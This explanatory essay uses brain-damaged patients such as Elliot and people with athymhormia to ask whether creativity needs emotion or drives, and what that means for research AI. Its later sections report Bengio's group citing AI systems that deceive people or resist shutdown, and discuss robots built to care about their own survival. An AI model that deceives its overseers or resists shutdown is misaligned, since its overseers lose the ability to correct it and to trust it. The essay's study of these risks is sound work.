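# Whether creativity and insight can be separated from emotion and self-questioning: evidence from brain-damaged patients and what it implies for research AI

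## The question, the terms, and how brain damage can test it

After an injury to the front of the brain or an operation on it, some people still score normally on intelligence tests but can no longer run their own lives. One of them, a man known as EVR, could spend hours deciding where to eat dinner. Other patients, with damage deeper in the brain, answer sensibly when questioned but otherwise sit and do nothing.

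Neurologists study such people for clues to how the healthy mind works. People who think about artificial intelligence have also taken an interest in these cases, because they bear on how to design a machine that does research. If new ideas come only from creatures that care, want and doubt, a machine that does original research will need something like those capacities too. If not, engineers could perhaps build a machine that makes discoveries but has no ambitions of its own.

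### Four questions in one

The question of whether creativity needs emotion is too coarse to answer, because people use "emotion" to mean reactions, preferences and urges, and self-questioning is different from all three. It helps to ask separately whether creative thought needs each of four things: felt emotion, valuation, drives of its own, and self-questioning.

An emotion is a bodily and mental response to something that matters to the creature having it. For example, when a car door swings open in front of a cyclist, her heart thumps and she is alarmed. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion, such as what the alarm is like for the cyclist.

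Valuation is any process that ranks options, thoughts or outcomes as better or worse, whether or not anyone feels it. A shopper who presses two avocados and keeps the softer one has valued them, probably with little or no emotion.

A drive is a lasting tendency to start and continue an activity without being asked, as when a neighbour weeds every Saturday. Drives and feelings usually occur together in people, so they are easy to confuse. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on whether a superintelligent machine would be curious, distinguishes the impulse to investigate new things from the enjoyment people take in following it. A system could have the impulse without the enjoyment.

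Self-questioning covers four activities. A person can doubt a belief (going back to check the front door), regret a choice (wishing, on a delayed bus, that he had travelled another way), judge his own confidence (saying that a meeting starts at "three, I'm fairly sure"), or think about himself (wondering whether he is an anxious person). A mind that does one of these need not do the others.

Creativity means producing ideas that are new and also useful or apt, as when a cook with no rolling pin uses a wine bottle. Insight means solving a problem by seeing it in a new way, often suddenly. For example, someone who has been pushing at a door notices the rail above it and slides the door open.

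An ordinary chess program has valuation and almost nothing else on the list. It gives a number to each position it examines and picks the move that leads to the best one. Nobody has reason to think it feels anything, and it sits idle until a person starts a game. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, the learned version of this number comes from a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from the present state. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used chess to explain the idea in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). His example was a player who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong, without finishing the game.

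Other machines have different ingredients. A robot vacuum cleaner that leaves its dock every morning has a minimal kind of drive but feels no regret. A spam filter that passes doubtful messages to a human has a crude measure of its own confidence but no view of itself. These examples show that the ingredients are distinct, but not that a machine or a person could be creative with only one or two of them.

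A system has a full agent personality if it has lasting goals, starts actions on its own, has a model of itself, and has a stable character. For example, a colleague might pursue her own projects, begin them unprompted, know what she is bad at, and behave consistently from week to week. Healthy adults nearly always have all four parts, so it is hard to tell from watching them which parts creative thought depends on. Brain damage can help answer this because it sometimes removes one part and leaves the rest.

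### Four regions of the brain

Most of the relevant evidence concerns four regions. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. A popular theory is that it puts the value of different things, such as a meal and a sum of money, on a common scale so that a person can compare them. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews studies of patients with damage there and finds only patchy support for the theory. The patients have trouble updating what they have learned about an option when its value changes. But they still make simple choices readily, though less consistently than healthy people.

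The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, is responsible for much of planning and working memory (holding information in mind and rearranging it), according to the review *The prefrontal cortex*. In *Neurobehavioral Abnormalities Associated with Executive Dysfunction after Traumatic Brain Injury*, Wood and Worthington (2017) use a common shorthand in which the upper lateral part handles "cold" functions such as logic and planning, while the ventromedial part and the adjacent area above the eye sockets handle "hot" ones such as empathy and social judgement.

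The amygdala, a small cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, helps to prioritise threats. In *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015) asked people to search for a face in a crowd. Healthy volunteers find angry faces faster than happy ones, but two patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides found happy faces faster. A review titled *The amygdala* reports that people also need this region for tasks in which they work for rewards.

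The basal ganglia, clusters of cells beneath the cortex, help turn motivation into action. People normally try harder for a bigger reward. Messimeris and colleagues report that damage to one part of the basal ganglia abolishes this tendency, while ventromedial damage only weakens it.

### What a dissociation shows

A dissociation is a finding that damage impairs one ability and spares another. An example with three invented patients and two invented tests shows what we can infer from a dissociation. Healthy people average 100 on each test, and a score below 70 counts as impaired.

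| Patient | Puzzle-solving | Everyday planning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 61 |
| B | 64 | 98 |
| C | 38 | 52 |

Patient A alone gives only a single dissociation, in which puzzle solving is intact and planning is impaired. This does not show that the brain has separate machinery for the two, because planning may simply be harder. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) illustrates this with walking and running. Many people walk normally but can hardly run, because running puts more strain on the same legs. Psychologists call a misleading dissociation of this kind a resource artefact.

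Patient B makes that explanation much harder to defend. B fails the puzzles that A finds easy but can do the planning that A cannot, so together the two patients form a double dissociation. Suppose both tests draw on a single system, injury leaves each patient with some amount of its capacity, and more capacity never lowers a score. A's better puzzle score would then mean that A has more capacity left, while B's better planning score would mean that B has more. Both cannot be true, so these assumptions cannot all be true.

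The patients' scores need to cross over, meaning that each patient does better than the other on one of the tests. A and C don't meet this condition. A is better at puzzles than at planning, and C is better at planning than at puzzles, but A beats C on both tests. One system could produce all four scores if puzzle-solving held up under mild damage and then collapsed, while planning declined steadily. A would then be a mild case and C a severe one. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains this problem, which the psychologist Tim Shallice had identified earlier. Researchers also need a rule for when the difference between a single patient's scores is large enough to count as a dissociation. Otherwise, someone who scores 71 on one test and 69 on the other would qualify. *Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) proposes using statistical tests to decide such cases.

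Evidence from two real patients overturned a theory of memory in this way. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted the theory. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits. KF, another patient, could recall only the first of two spoken digits after a head injury, yet he learned new material normally. When Shallice first heard about KF, he told the colleague who had described him that this was "theoretically impossible". According to Davies, models with a second route into long-term memory replaced the theory.

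KF was more informative than HM. The old theory claimed that one ability needs another, and only a patient who has lost the second ability but kept the first can count against such a claim. No number of patients like HM could have done so. Likewise, the evidence against the claim that creative thought needs emotion would be a patient who has no emotion but still has good ideas. A patient with reduced emotion would not be enough, because Chater and Ganis note that a system at half capacity may be adequate for one task and too weak for another, and half the normal capacity for emotion may be adequate for creative thought.

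A patient's loss of both emotion and creativity is weaker evidence that the two are inseparable than it appears to be. They might depend on different but neighbouring areas of the brain that one injury destroyed.

Even a clean crossover does not prove that two abilities depend on separate modules. Chater and Ganis took the small circuit that stores one bit in a computer's memory and gave it two tasks: repeating each letter as it came in, or holding on to one letter and ignoring the rest. They then tested thirty ways of damaging it. Five stopped only the repeating, nine stopped only the holding, and sixteen stopped both. The same handful of logic gates does both jobs, yet a neuropsychologist reading these results would draw a diagram with one module for repeating and another for holding.

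Davies accepts such examples and is not much troubled by them. He argues that no science deduces its theories from its data, and that it is enough if evidence from patients shifts the balance between competing explanations. That seems right, though how far the balance should shift depends on what else could have produced the patients' scores.

### Where the method is weak

Brain damage rarely affects only one function, because strokes follow blood vessels and a blow to the head injures whatever lies in its path. Messimeris and colleagues describe a gambling task in which patients with ventromedial damage felt no regret over the gambles they had passed up. The ventromedial damage seemed to explain this, but further studies pointed to damage in the neighboring ventrolateral region. Pooling patients doesn't remove the problem, because no two injuries are identical. According to *Understanding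 the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* (2025), a group's average may describe only some of its members, or none.

Brains also reorganise after injury. Inferring how a healthy mind works from a patient assumes that injury removes parts without adding new ones. Even if this is true, patients can compensate for a loss by using their intact parts differently. Messimeris and colleagues mention compensation as a possible reason why ventromedial patients choose as well as they do, since other areas, including part of the basal ganglia, may take over. A patient may therefore have rebuilt an ability that looks spared years after an injury. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) goes further, proposing compensation, with its trade-offs, as one possible source of double dissociations.

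The weakness that matters most for creativity is that tests can miss the deficit. Wood and Worthington describe the "frontal paradox", in which people with normal intelligence, memory and speech repeat the same mistakes in daily life and don't learn from them. Standard tests often fail to detect this because the examiner chooses the problem, says when to begin, and keeps the patient working, which makes up for a patient's lost drive to start things. A good score then shows that the patient can solve a problem someone else has set, but not whether he would have thought of the problem himself, and thinking of problems is a large part of what researchers do.

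### Three views of the patients

The neurologist Antonio Damasio holds that intelligence needs emotion. In his account, bodily signals learned from experience mark options as good or bad, and people who lose those signals can reason well but still choose badly. Smigrodzki (2005), in a mailing-list message titled *The athymhormic AI*, took the opposite view, that a mind can understand (and perhaps invent) with no drives of its own, so a useful AI could be a "pure epistemic engine". Smigrodzki based this on athymhormia, the loss of self-started thought and action after damage to deep brain circuits. A third view is that thinking needs valuation but not feeling. Yudkowsky (2005), replying under the same title, argued that any thinker must decide what to think about and where to use its computing power. Twenty years later, Sutskever retold a patient's case to Patel and suggested that emotion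 works in people something like a value function, which leaves room for a machine that has such a function but feels nothing.

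## The view that intelligence needs emotion

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio writes that he grew up being told to keep a cool head, and that he pictured reason and emotion as separate systems in the brain. He gave up this picture after meeting the patient EVR, whom the book calls Elliot.

### The man called Elliot

Paul Eslinger and Damasio described Elliot in detail in 1985. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) calls his case probably the best-documented example of changed behaviour after damage to the underside of the frontal lobes. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), he was 35 and had been prudent and responsible before surgeons operated on him for a brain tumour.

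The tumour was benign, but it had grown to the size of a small orange just above the nasal cavities and was pressing on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed the tumour and the frontal tissue it had destroyed. Later scans showed damage to the ventromedial area on both sides. The damage extended well beyond that area on the right, where the nerve fibres under the cortex were also gone and much of the frontal lobe no longer worked.

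Elliot still did well on tests. Damasio's chapter on him gives no scores from before the tumour, so his results can only be compared with other people's. His IQ was in the superior range, and he scored average or better on every part of the standard adult intelligence test. He also passed tests that patients with frontal damage often fail. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many of these patients keep using the old rule, but Elliot completed six rounds of sorting in seventy cards. In another test, he made reasonable estimates of things that nobody knows offhand, such as the number of giraffes in New York City.

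One possible explanation was that Elliot had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. Jeffrey Saver, a colleague of Damasio's, tested this with five tasks, and he and Damasio published the work in 1991.

| Task | Example | Elliot's result |
|---|---|---|
| Think of ways out of an awkward situation | Someone has broken a spouse's flower pot and wants to prevent a row | As many relevant ideas as the comparison group |
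| Consider consequences | A bank teller hands over too much money | Better than the comparison group |
| Find the means to a social goal | Explain how a newcomer to a neighbourhood came to have many good friends there | Faultless, in Damasio's judgement |
| Predict what happens next | Pick the cartoon panel that most likely follows | Normal |
| Resolve a moral dilemma | Should a man steal a drug to save his wife's life? | Between the fourth and fifth of five stages of moral reasoning |

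At the end of one session, after listing many sensible options, Elliot smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio thinks the tasks missed the problem because only the last one required Elliot to make a choice. The situations also didn't change in response to his answers. A real spouse would answer back, which would change the situation, and Elliot might have to keep coming up with new options for days.

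Elliot did very badly outside the laboratory. He needed prompting to get started in the morning. At work he might begin sorting a client's documents, become absorbed in one and read it for the rest of the day, or spend a whole afternoon considering whether to sort by date or by size. His employer dismissed him after repeated warnings, and so did other employers. He collected junk and started a string of businesses. He went into partnership with a disreputable man against his friends' advice, and lost all his savings when the venture went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried briefly and divorced again. When Damasio met him, he was living in the care of a sibling, and the authorities were refusing him disability payments because he seemed able to work.

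Damasio took some time to notice Elliot's lack of emotion. Elliot talked about these disasters as calmly as if they had happened to someone else, and the story upset Damasio more than it upset him. When Daniel Tranel, another colleague, showed him pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that used to stir him no longer caused any reaction, good or bad. Damasio then studied twelve patients with similar damage, and all of them made poor decisions and showed little emotion.

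Elliot's story has changed a little in the retelling. The website Silicon Canals says he scored in the superior range on every test, but some of his scores were only average. *Caring Machines*, an essay published by Edge, describes a man who struggled to decide what to eat for lunch, when to see a doctor and which colour of pen to use in his calendar. The lunch probably comes from EVR's long deliberations about where to have dinner, but Damasio's chapter on Elliot doesn't mention pens, and his story about an appointment concerns a patient he does not name. The most important change is that, in the Edge essay, brain damage destroyed the man's emotions and left him unable to act. In Damasio's account, Elliot's emotions were much weaker but not absent (he had a quiet sense of humour and occasionally flashed into anger), and he acted often, though much of what he did was foolish.

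Damasio sees Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, as a forerunner of Elliot. Gage's character reportedly changed in 1848 after an explosion drove an iron bar through the front of his head. How long the change lasted is uncertain. The local newspaper, which Loring and Meador quote, at first reported him "in full possession of his reason". The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan points out that Gage later drove stagecoaches in Chile for years.

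### How a gut feeling could help someone choose

Damasio explains his patients with the somatic marker hypothesis (*soma* is Greek for body). Suppose a woman is looking for a flat. Two years ago she lived above a bar and spent many nights awake, tense and furious. Her brain stored a link between living above a bar and the state her body was in. Damasio thinks the prefrontal cortex does this, because it receives signals about both the outside world and the body.

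Now she is reading through ten listings, and one of the cheapest flats is above a pub. As soon as she pictures living there, the stored link brings back some of the old bodily state, and her stomach tightens. Damasio also allows for what he calls an "as if" loop, in which the brain simulates the bodily state without the body reacting. She may not be aware of any of this and may just move on to the next listing. In each case she rules out the flat above the pub before comparing any rents. A good memory has the opposite effect, so a flat beside a park might hold her attention. She then weighs up the remaining flats in the ordinary way.

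Damasio's unnamed patient seems to have lacked this mechanism. When offered two dates for his next visit, a few days apart, he took out his diary and spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including the likely weather. Finally someone told him to come on the second date. "That's fine," he said, and put the diary away. Most people would have begun to feel silly after a minute or two and picked a date at random. His calm had been useful the day before, when he saw the driver ahead of him panic, brake and slide into a ditch on an icy road, and then drove steadily across the same patch of ice. Damasio accepts that emotion can spoil a decision, but he argues that too little emotion can do as much harm as too much.

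Damasio argues that people cannot make decisions by reasoning alone because they cannot hold enough in mind. Suppose a choice offers ten options, each with ten possible outcomes, and each outcome leads to ten more. That makes 1,000 futures to compare, and anyone who tries will lose track. If gut feelings rule out seven of every ten possibilities at each stage, only 27 futures remain.

Damasio also argues more generally that a mind can attend to only a few thoughts at once, so it has to rank them, and to rank them it needs a standard. He proposes that somatic markers supply the standard and also help to keep attention and working memory on whatever ranks highest. This extends the theory from everyday choices to intelligence in general. For example, a mathematician with a hundred half-formed ideas has to decide which one to spend the next six months on. If Damasio is right, without somatic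 markers she could have as much trouble choosing among her ideas as Elliot had with his documents.

### From patients to machines

The idea that a thinking machine might need emotions is older than Damasio's book. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the question was whether machines could be intelligent without any emotions. Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, cited Damasio's patients in *Affective Computing* (1997) to argue that computers would need something like emotions to make good decisions.

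People soon cited the patients in online debates too. In 1998 a member of a mailing list suggested removing most of the emotions from an AI, arguing that scientists block out their emotions when working on hard problems. In *Re: The AI revolution*, Sandberg (1998) replied that as a scientist he found such work highly emotional, and that his curiosity, frustration, surprise, boredom and ambition all helped him think. He cited Damasio's patients and argued that an AI that did not care about results would answer "So what?" if told that a reactor was about to explode, and would act at random or not at all.

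Sandberg also compared emotions to alpha-beta pruning, a method that chess programs use to examine fewer positions. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then examines a second move and finds that the opponent could reply by taking its queen for nothing. The program can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because a good opponent will take the queen.

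The comparison explains why a filter is useful, but it makes emotion seem more reliable than it is. Alpha-beta pruning skips only lines of play that cannot change the program's choice, whereas a tightening stomach can put the flat-hunter off a good flat even if the pub closed last month. The chess program also prunes without feeling anything, so the comparison is better evidence that a thinker needs a filter than that it needs emotions.

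Like Sandberg, Damasio gives an example of emotion in creative work. Two Austrian psychologists measured the pulse of the conductor Herbert von Karajan while he recorded a Beethoven overture. His pulse rose more in the emotional passages than in the physically strenuous ones. It rose far less when he had to make an emergency take-off in his private jet. Sandberg's curiosity and Karajan's pulse are good evidence that strong emotion can accompany creative work, but they don't show whether the work would have suffered without it.

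Damasio's argument from limited memory seems weak when applied to machines, because a computer can easily keep track of 1,000 futures. In *Emotional control* (2011), the physicist Claudius Gros replies that information, time and computing power will always be scarce, because even a vastly intelligent machine could know and predict only a tiny part of the world. No machine could calculate the best way to spend its whole future, so it would need a rough method for deciding what to aim at next. In animals, that method is emotion. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin spread through large areas of the brain and change how it operates, for example by switching it from concentrating on a task to exploring. Emotions can also change the goal itself. Someone playing chess usually tries to win, but a father playing his young daughter may try to lose without letting her notice.

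Ten years later, Gros turned the idea into something a programmer could build. *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (Gros, 2021) describes an agent that chooses whether to play Go, play chess or chat. After each game, it rates the experience for satisfaction, challenge and boredom. A game might count as boring if the agent's estimated chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout. The agent also has a "character", which is the mixture of these states that it prefers, and it changes how often it picks each activity until its experience matches its character. Suppose it prefers to be bored 20% of the time, and finds 40% of chess games and 10% of Go games boring. If boredom were the only state considered, it would play chess in one game out of three.

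The agent in this design need not feel bored. Gros acknowledges that his synthetic emotions serve the same functions as human ones but need not feel like anything. He thinks feelings have an extra use in people, who can restrain an urge only if they are aware of it. A person who feels hungry can decide not to eat, while a creature unaware of its hunger would just go for the food. His agent has valuation, and perhaps a drive, rather than emotion in the usual sense.

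Gros also concedes that specialised systems work well without emotional control as long as people choose their tasks, and he expects such systems to remain the better investment for most purposes. A research machine that investigated only the questions scientists gave it might be one of them. But Gros finds it implausible that a superintelligent robot would have no emotions and simply wait to be given a task.

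Damasio was cautious about machines at first. When Lenzen asked him in *Feeling Our Emotions* (2005) whether people would ever create artificial feelings, he replied that an organism can feel only if its brain represents the body and the changes in it. He thought it unclear whether a machine could ever develop this, or whether anyone would want it to.

By 2019, Damasio and Kingston Man were proposing robots that regulate themselves as living things do, by keeping their internal conditions within safe limits. Their paper, as discussed on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, suggests that a robot that monitored its own condition, partly through sensors in a soft skin, would have an artificial equivalent of feeling. They expect this to make robots protect themselves and to bring their intelligence closer to that of living things. They recognise that people may fear a robot with an interest in its own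 survival, and they suggest giving it empathy as well.

The blog SelfAwarePatterns doubts that building robots to regulate their own bodies would produce general intelligence. Many animal species regulated their bodies before one of them developed abstract thought, so these robots might only behave like animals. The blog also raises a concern about creating machines that want to survive and then forcing them to work for people.

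The Edge essay *Caring Machines* starts from a similar view of the mind but reaches a much more reassuring conclusion. It argues that deciding means wanting one outcome more than another, and that wanting is an emotion, so a machine without feelings can solve problems but cannot decide anything. The essay compares such a machine to a severely depressed patient who stays in bed all day because nothing promises any pleasure. It concludes that people have nothing to fear from thinking machines unless the machines can also feel. If this is true, an unfeeling research machine would be safe, but it would never choose a question to work on. Elliot's case is poor evidence for this view, though, because he still started businesses and remarried after losing much of his emotion.

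### What the argument needs

Elliot's case shows that a creative machine needs emotion only if several other things are also true. One is that his loss of emotion caused his bad decisions. His injury destroyed much of the right frontal lobe as well as the ventromedial area, so it might have impaired his planning directly and dulled his emotions separately. The twelve later patients had similar injuries, so their cases cannot show whether losing emotion caused the bad decisions.

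The argument also has to apply to having ideas, not just to choosing between them. Elliot's results are a problem for Damasio here, because Elliot thought of as many ways to placate the owner of the flower pot as other people did. The results aren't decisive, since the examiner supplied the problem and counted relevant solutions rather than original ones. But they fit Damasio's conclusion that Elliot's difficulty came late in the process, at or near the point of choice. Someone who can produce ideas but not choose among them has lost a large part of creativity, though not all of it, and another person could perhaps choose for him, as the laboratory staff did with the appointment.

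The view also requires emotion to be necessary for intelligence, not just helpful. *The Functional Role of the Periphery in Emotional Language Comprehension* (Havas and Matheson, 2013) describes an experiment in which people read sentences before and two weeks after a cosmetic botox injection that paralysed the muscle used for frowning. After the injection, they took longer to understand angry and sad sentences, but not happy ones. Feedback from the face apparently helps people to read about unpleasant events, but they can manage without it.

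The filter may not have to be emotional at all. Damasio allows that somatic markers can work without the person noticing, and that the brain can simulate the bodily reaction. If a marker requires neither a feeling nor a reaction in the body, it begins to look like the score a chess program gives to a position.

Finally, the argument works only if what is true of brains is also true of machines. Somatic markers come from a body's need to stay alive, which gives a brain its earliest standard of good and bad. A computer has no such need unless someone builds it in, as Man and Damasio propose, so proponents must show that nothing else could give a machine a standard for ranking its ideas.

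## The view that understanding and invention need no drives of their own

The best human evidence that understanding doesn't depend on drives comes from people with athymhormia. They start almost nothing on their own, but many can still think well when someone asks them to. Elliot is weaker evidence, because he went on starting businesses after he lost much of his emotion.

### People who stop when left alone

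Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, retells the case of a 19-year-old woman in Corsica with brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the village square for a short rest, and after sunset she was still sitting in the same position. On another day she lay down under an umbrella on a beach and stayed there after the shade had moved off her. Her parents found her badly sunburnt.

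Two French psychiatrists coined the word athymhormia in 1922, from Greek words for mood and impulse, to describe some patients with schizophrenia. In the 1980s neurologists began to report a similar condition after small injuries to the basal ganglia. The injuries followed a wasp sting in one of the first patients, carbon monoxide poisoning in several, and small strokes in others. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients with normal intellect and little or no trouble moving, whose inertia lifted when someone stimulated them. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later reported eight patients with the same combination of lost drive and preserved intellect.

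The patients' thoughts seem to stop as well. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) reports that patients typically describe their minds as empty when nothing is stimulating them. Habib followed one patient for more than seven years, a university professor who had once been so energetic that he started work at three in the morning. Now he would sit opposite his neurologist in silence, apparently seeing nothing odd about it, until he was asked a question, which he answered briefly and sensibly. Whenever the neurologist asked what had been on his mind during the silence, he said he had been thinking of nothing.

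The professor was not depressed. Depressed people tend to dwell on sad thoughts, but he had none and never seemed bored or anxious. He said of himself, "I have no go." He still did some of his teaching and attended board meetings, but only out of routine, and he never spoke first at the meetings.

Athymhormia usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to a loop of connections. The loop runs from the inner surface of the frontal lobes to the basal ganglia, then to the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and back. Habib argues that a break anywhere in the loop can cause the condition if it affects both sides. One of his patients had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, but developed athymhormia only several years later, when a second stroke damaged the fibres leading to the left caudate.

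Habib compares the loop to a gear that turns two others, one for movement and one for thought. When the first gear breaks, the other two stop, but they still work if something outside turns them. This model, which he admits is speculative, places the fault between emotion and action, so the patients may still have feelings even though their faces show little. If he is right, athymhormia shows at most that people can think without drives, and is poor evidence that they can think without emotion.

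### How well they think when prompted

Habib's article describes four patients in enough detail to compare what they did alone with what they could do for an examiner or carer.

| Patient | Damage | When left alone | When tested or prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired police officer, 64 | Small strokes in the basal ganglia on both sides | Never asked for food, even after a day without any | Normal, apart from moderate difficulty on tests of frontal lobe function |
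| University professor, 60 | Small strokes, mainly in the caudate on both sides | Sat silent and still | High intellectual level and intact memory, but very poor card sorting |
| Travelling salesman, 58 | Two small strokes in the thalamus | Went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day | Poor memory and reasoning at first, which recovered within a year |
| Woman, 19 | Carbon monoxide damage to the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia | Stayed on a bench until after sunset | Did things correctly if the prompt was strong enough |

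The salesman is probably the most informative of the four. Soon after his strokes, he had trouble with memory, abstract reasoning and initiative. Over the next twelve months his memory and reasoning recovered but his initiative did not, so his reasoning evidently didn't depend on whatever he still lacked.

The professor is harder to fit into the theory. In the card-sorting test that Elliot passed easily, the professor had not found even the first rule after 50 trials. He had an examiner in front of him, so a lack of prompting can't be the whole explanation. Of the tests he took, this one is also the most like research, because it requires working out an unstated rule.

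The professor's strokes may have damaged two circuits. The review *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* links the loss of self-started thought mainly to the globus pallidus, and difficulty with planning to a circuit that includes part of the caudate. His damage was in the caudate. The case report *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that patients who lose their initiative often also have trouble with planning and control, but some have no cognitive problems. The patients without cognitive problems support the view better than the professor does.

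Habib mentions that prompting sometimes fails to produce the right behaviour, and when it works the effect may not last. The salesman dropped whatever he was doing as soon as the encouragement stopped. The rest of the brain also may not be working normally in these patients. When Laplane and Levasseur's team scanned seven of their eight patients, the prefrontal cortex was less active than other parts of the brain.

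Schmidt, d'Arc and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, suspected that the patients could no longer turn an expected reward into effort, and tested this with a handgrip. In one task, the experimenters told people how hard to squeeze. In the other, people could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The patients adjusted their grip to the instructions but not to the amount of money they could win. Weak hands can't explain this, since the patients squeezed harder when told to.

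Drugs can partly restore motivation lost to brain damage. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes one profoundly apathetic patient. Rewards had little effect on the patient's responses in two tasks that measured eye movements. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, helped somewhat. A drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors helped more, and the patient became more motivated and sociable.

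These patients may have lost more than their drives. In *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017) asked people with damage to the globus pallidus and a nearby region whether various rewards were worth various amounts of effort. Rewards influenced them less than usual, but effort put them off as much as usual. Their illness was different from the professor's, but the result suggests that damage in this area can weaken one part of valuation and leave another intact.

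### Machines without the motivating circuit

Smigrodzki had been arguing on the mailing list that an AI built like a cortex "without much else" would be unlikely to turn against its owners. He reasoned that people have complex circuits that produce motivation, so a machine without such circuits shouldn't start wanting things by accident. A week later he found Habib's article, which seemed to describe people in whom these circuits had broken. He predicted that the first useful general AI would be at least mildly athymhormic, rather than "Friendly", his and Yudkowsky's word for an AI with goals that are good for people.

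Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, made a similar claim in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He thinks intelligence comes from the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which learns a model of the world, while drives come from older parts of the brain. A machine modelled on the neocortex alone would therefore have no drives unless its builders added some. Hawkins compares the machine's knowledge to a map, which a general can use to plan an attack and a trader to plan a journey.

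Athymhormia fits this division fairly well, because the damage usually lies beneath the cortex. But the patients had drives for most of their lives. The professor learned his subject over decades of getting up at three in the morning, before his strokes. His case suggests that a person can use knowledge without much drive. It doesn't show that he could have acquired the knowledge that way, or that a child born with the same damage would have learned to talk.

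A machine might avoid this problem, since engineers can choose what it learns from and train it for as long as they like. Smigrodzki and Hawkins say little about whether it would then pick up drives from the training. In the mailing-list message and *A Thousand Brains* respectively, they infer what a machine would lack from what is in the brain. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, starts instead from how developers make AI systems.

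### What training selects for

Drexler published his argument in 2025 and revised it in January 2026 under the title *The Resource Frame*. He thinks people expect an intelligent machine to want to survive because every intelligent thing they have met was an animal. Evolution selected animals for staying alive and reproducing. Rabbits that didn't run from foxes left few descendants, however clever they were, so rabbits today have a strong interest in their own safety.

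Developers select AI systems for how well they do tasks. During training, a program makes many small changes to the numbers inside a model and keeps those that reduce the model's errors on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers also compare designs and keep the ones that perform best. A model never has to keep itself in existence to pass on what it has learned. Developers can copy the best features of even a discarded model into the next one.

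Drexler concludes that the default result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role and otherwise does nothing. Learning from rewards doesn't have to change this. He points out that a system trained to win a game is not trained to want to play often, or to play at all. Like an ordinary chess program, it can value some positions over others without having a drive to play.

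Drexler concedes, though, that language models learn from text by people who want to go on living and to gain money and power. The models therefore learn to reproduce that behaviour and may do so when the context prompts it. He considers these learned patterns less dangerous than an animal's drives because developers can alter them, whereas an animal's whole body and mind are organised around survival. He also accepts that some training methods or designs could give a system lasting goals.

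Selecting AI systems for usefulness also has dangers. Drexler compares these systems to farm animals, which breeders have selected to suit people. Dairy cows give far more milk than their wild ancestors but need people to look after them. Systems selected to please people may become very good at giving them what they seem to want, which may harm people's judgement. Social media feeds already do something like this.

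Drexler's argument is persuasive against the claim that intelligence must bring a survival instinct, but it is weaker as a forecast. Developers want systems that can finish long jobs, and a system may do better at these if it persists through obstacles and sets itself smaller goals along the way. Selecting for performance could then favour something close to a drive. Drexler would reply that a system can store knowledge from one job to the next without having a self that it tries to preserve, and that he only has to show that some designs are safe, not that all are. Both points seem fair, but a safe design still has to be found.

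### How the Scientist AI would work

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, long used human intelligence, including its capacity for agency, as a model for his research. In *Introducing LawZero*, he asks whether it is still wise to imitate people as machines approach or pass human abilities. He and his colleagues are developing an alternative design, which they call the Scientist AI, at the nonprofit LawZero.

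In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are more worried than Drexler about ordinary training. They think that a model trained to imitate human writing is likely to imitate human drives too, and that rewarding it for answers people approve of makes the problem worse. They cite growing evidence of AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. On this account, a machine without drives is unlikely to appear by default, so developers have to train it differently from the start.

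*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three parts: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are what a system can do in the world. A burglar in a prison cell, for example, has intelligence and goals but few affordances. Each part is a matter of degree, and the plan is to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence.

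An earlier paper from the project, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), explains what counts as a goal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A spam filter trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference. But if its designers make one kind of message count twice as much as the other, the filter has a very simple preference.

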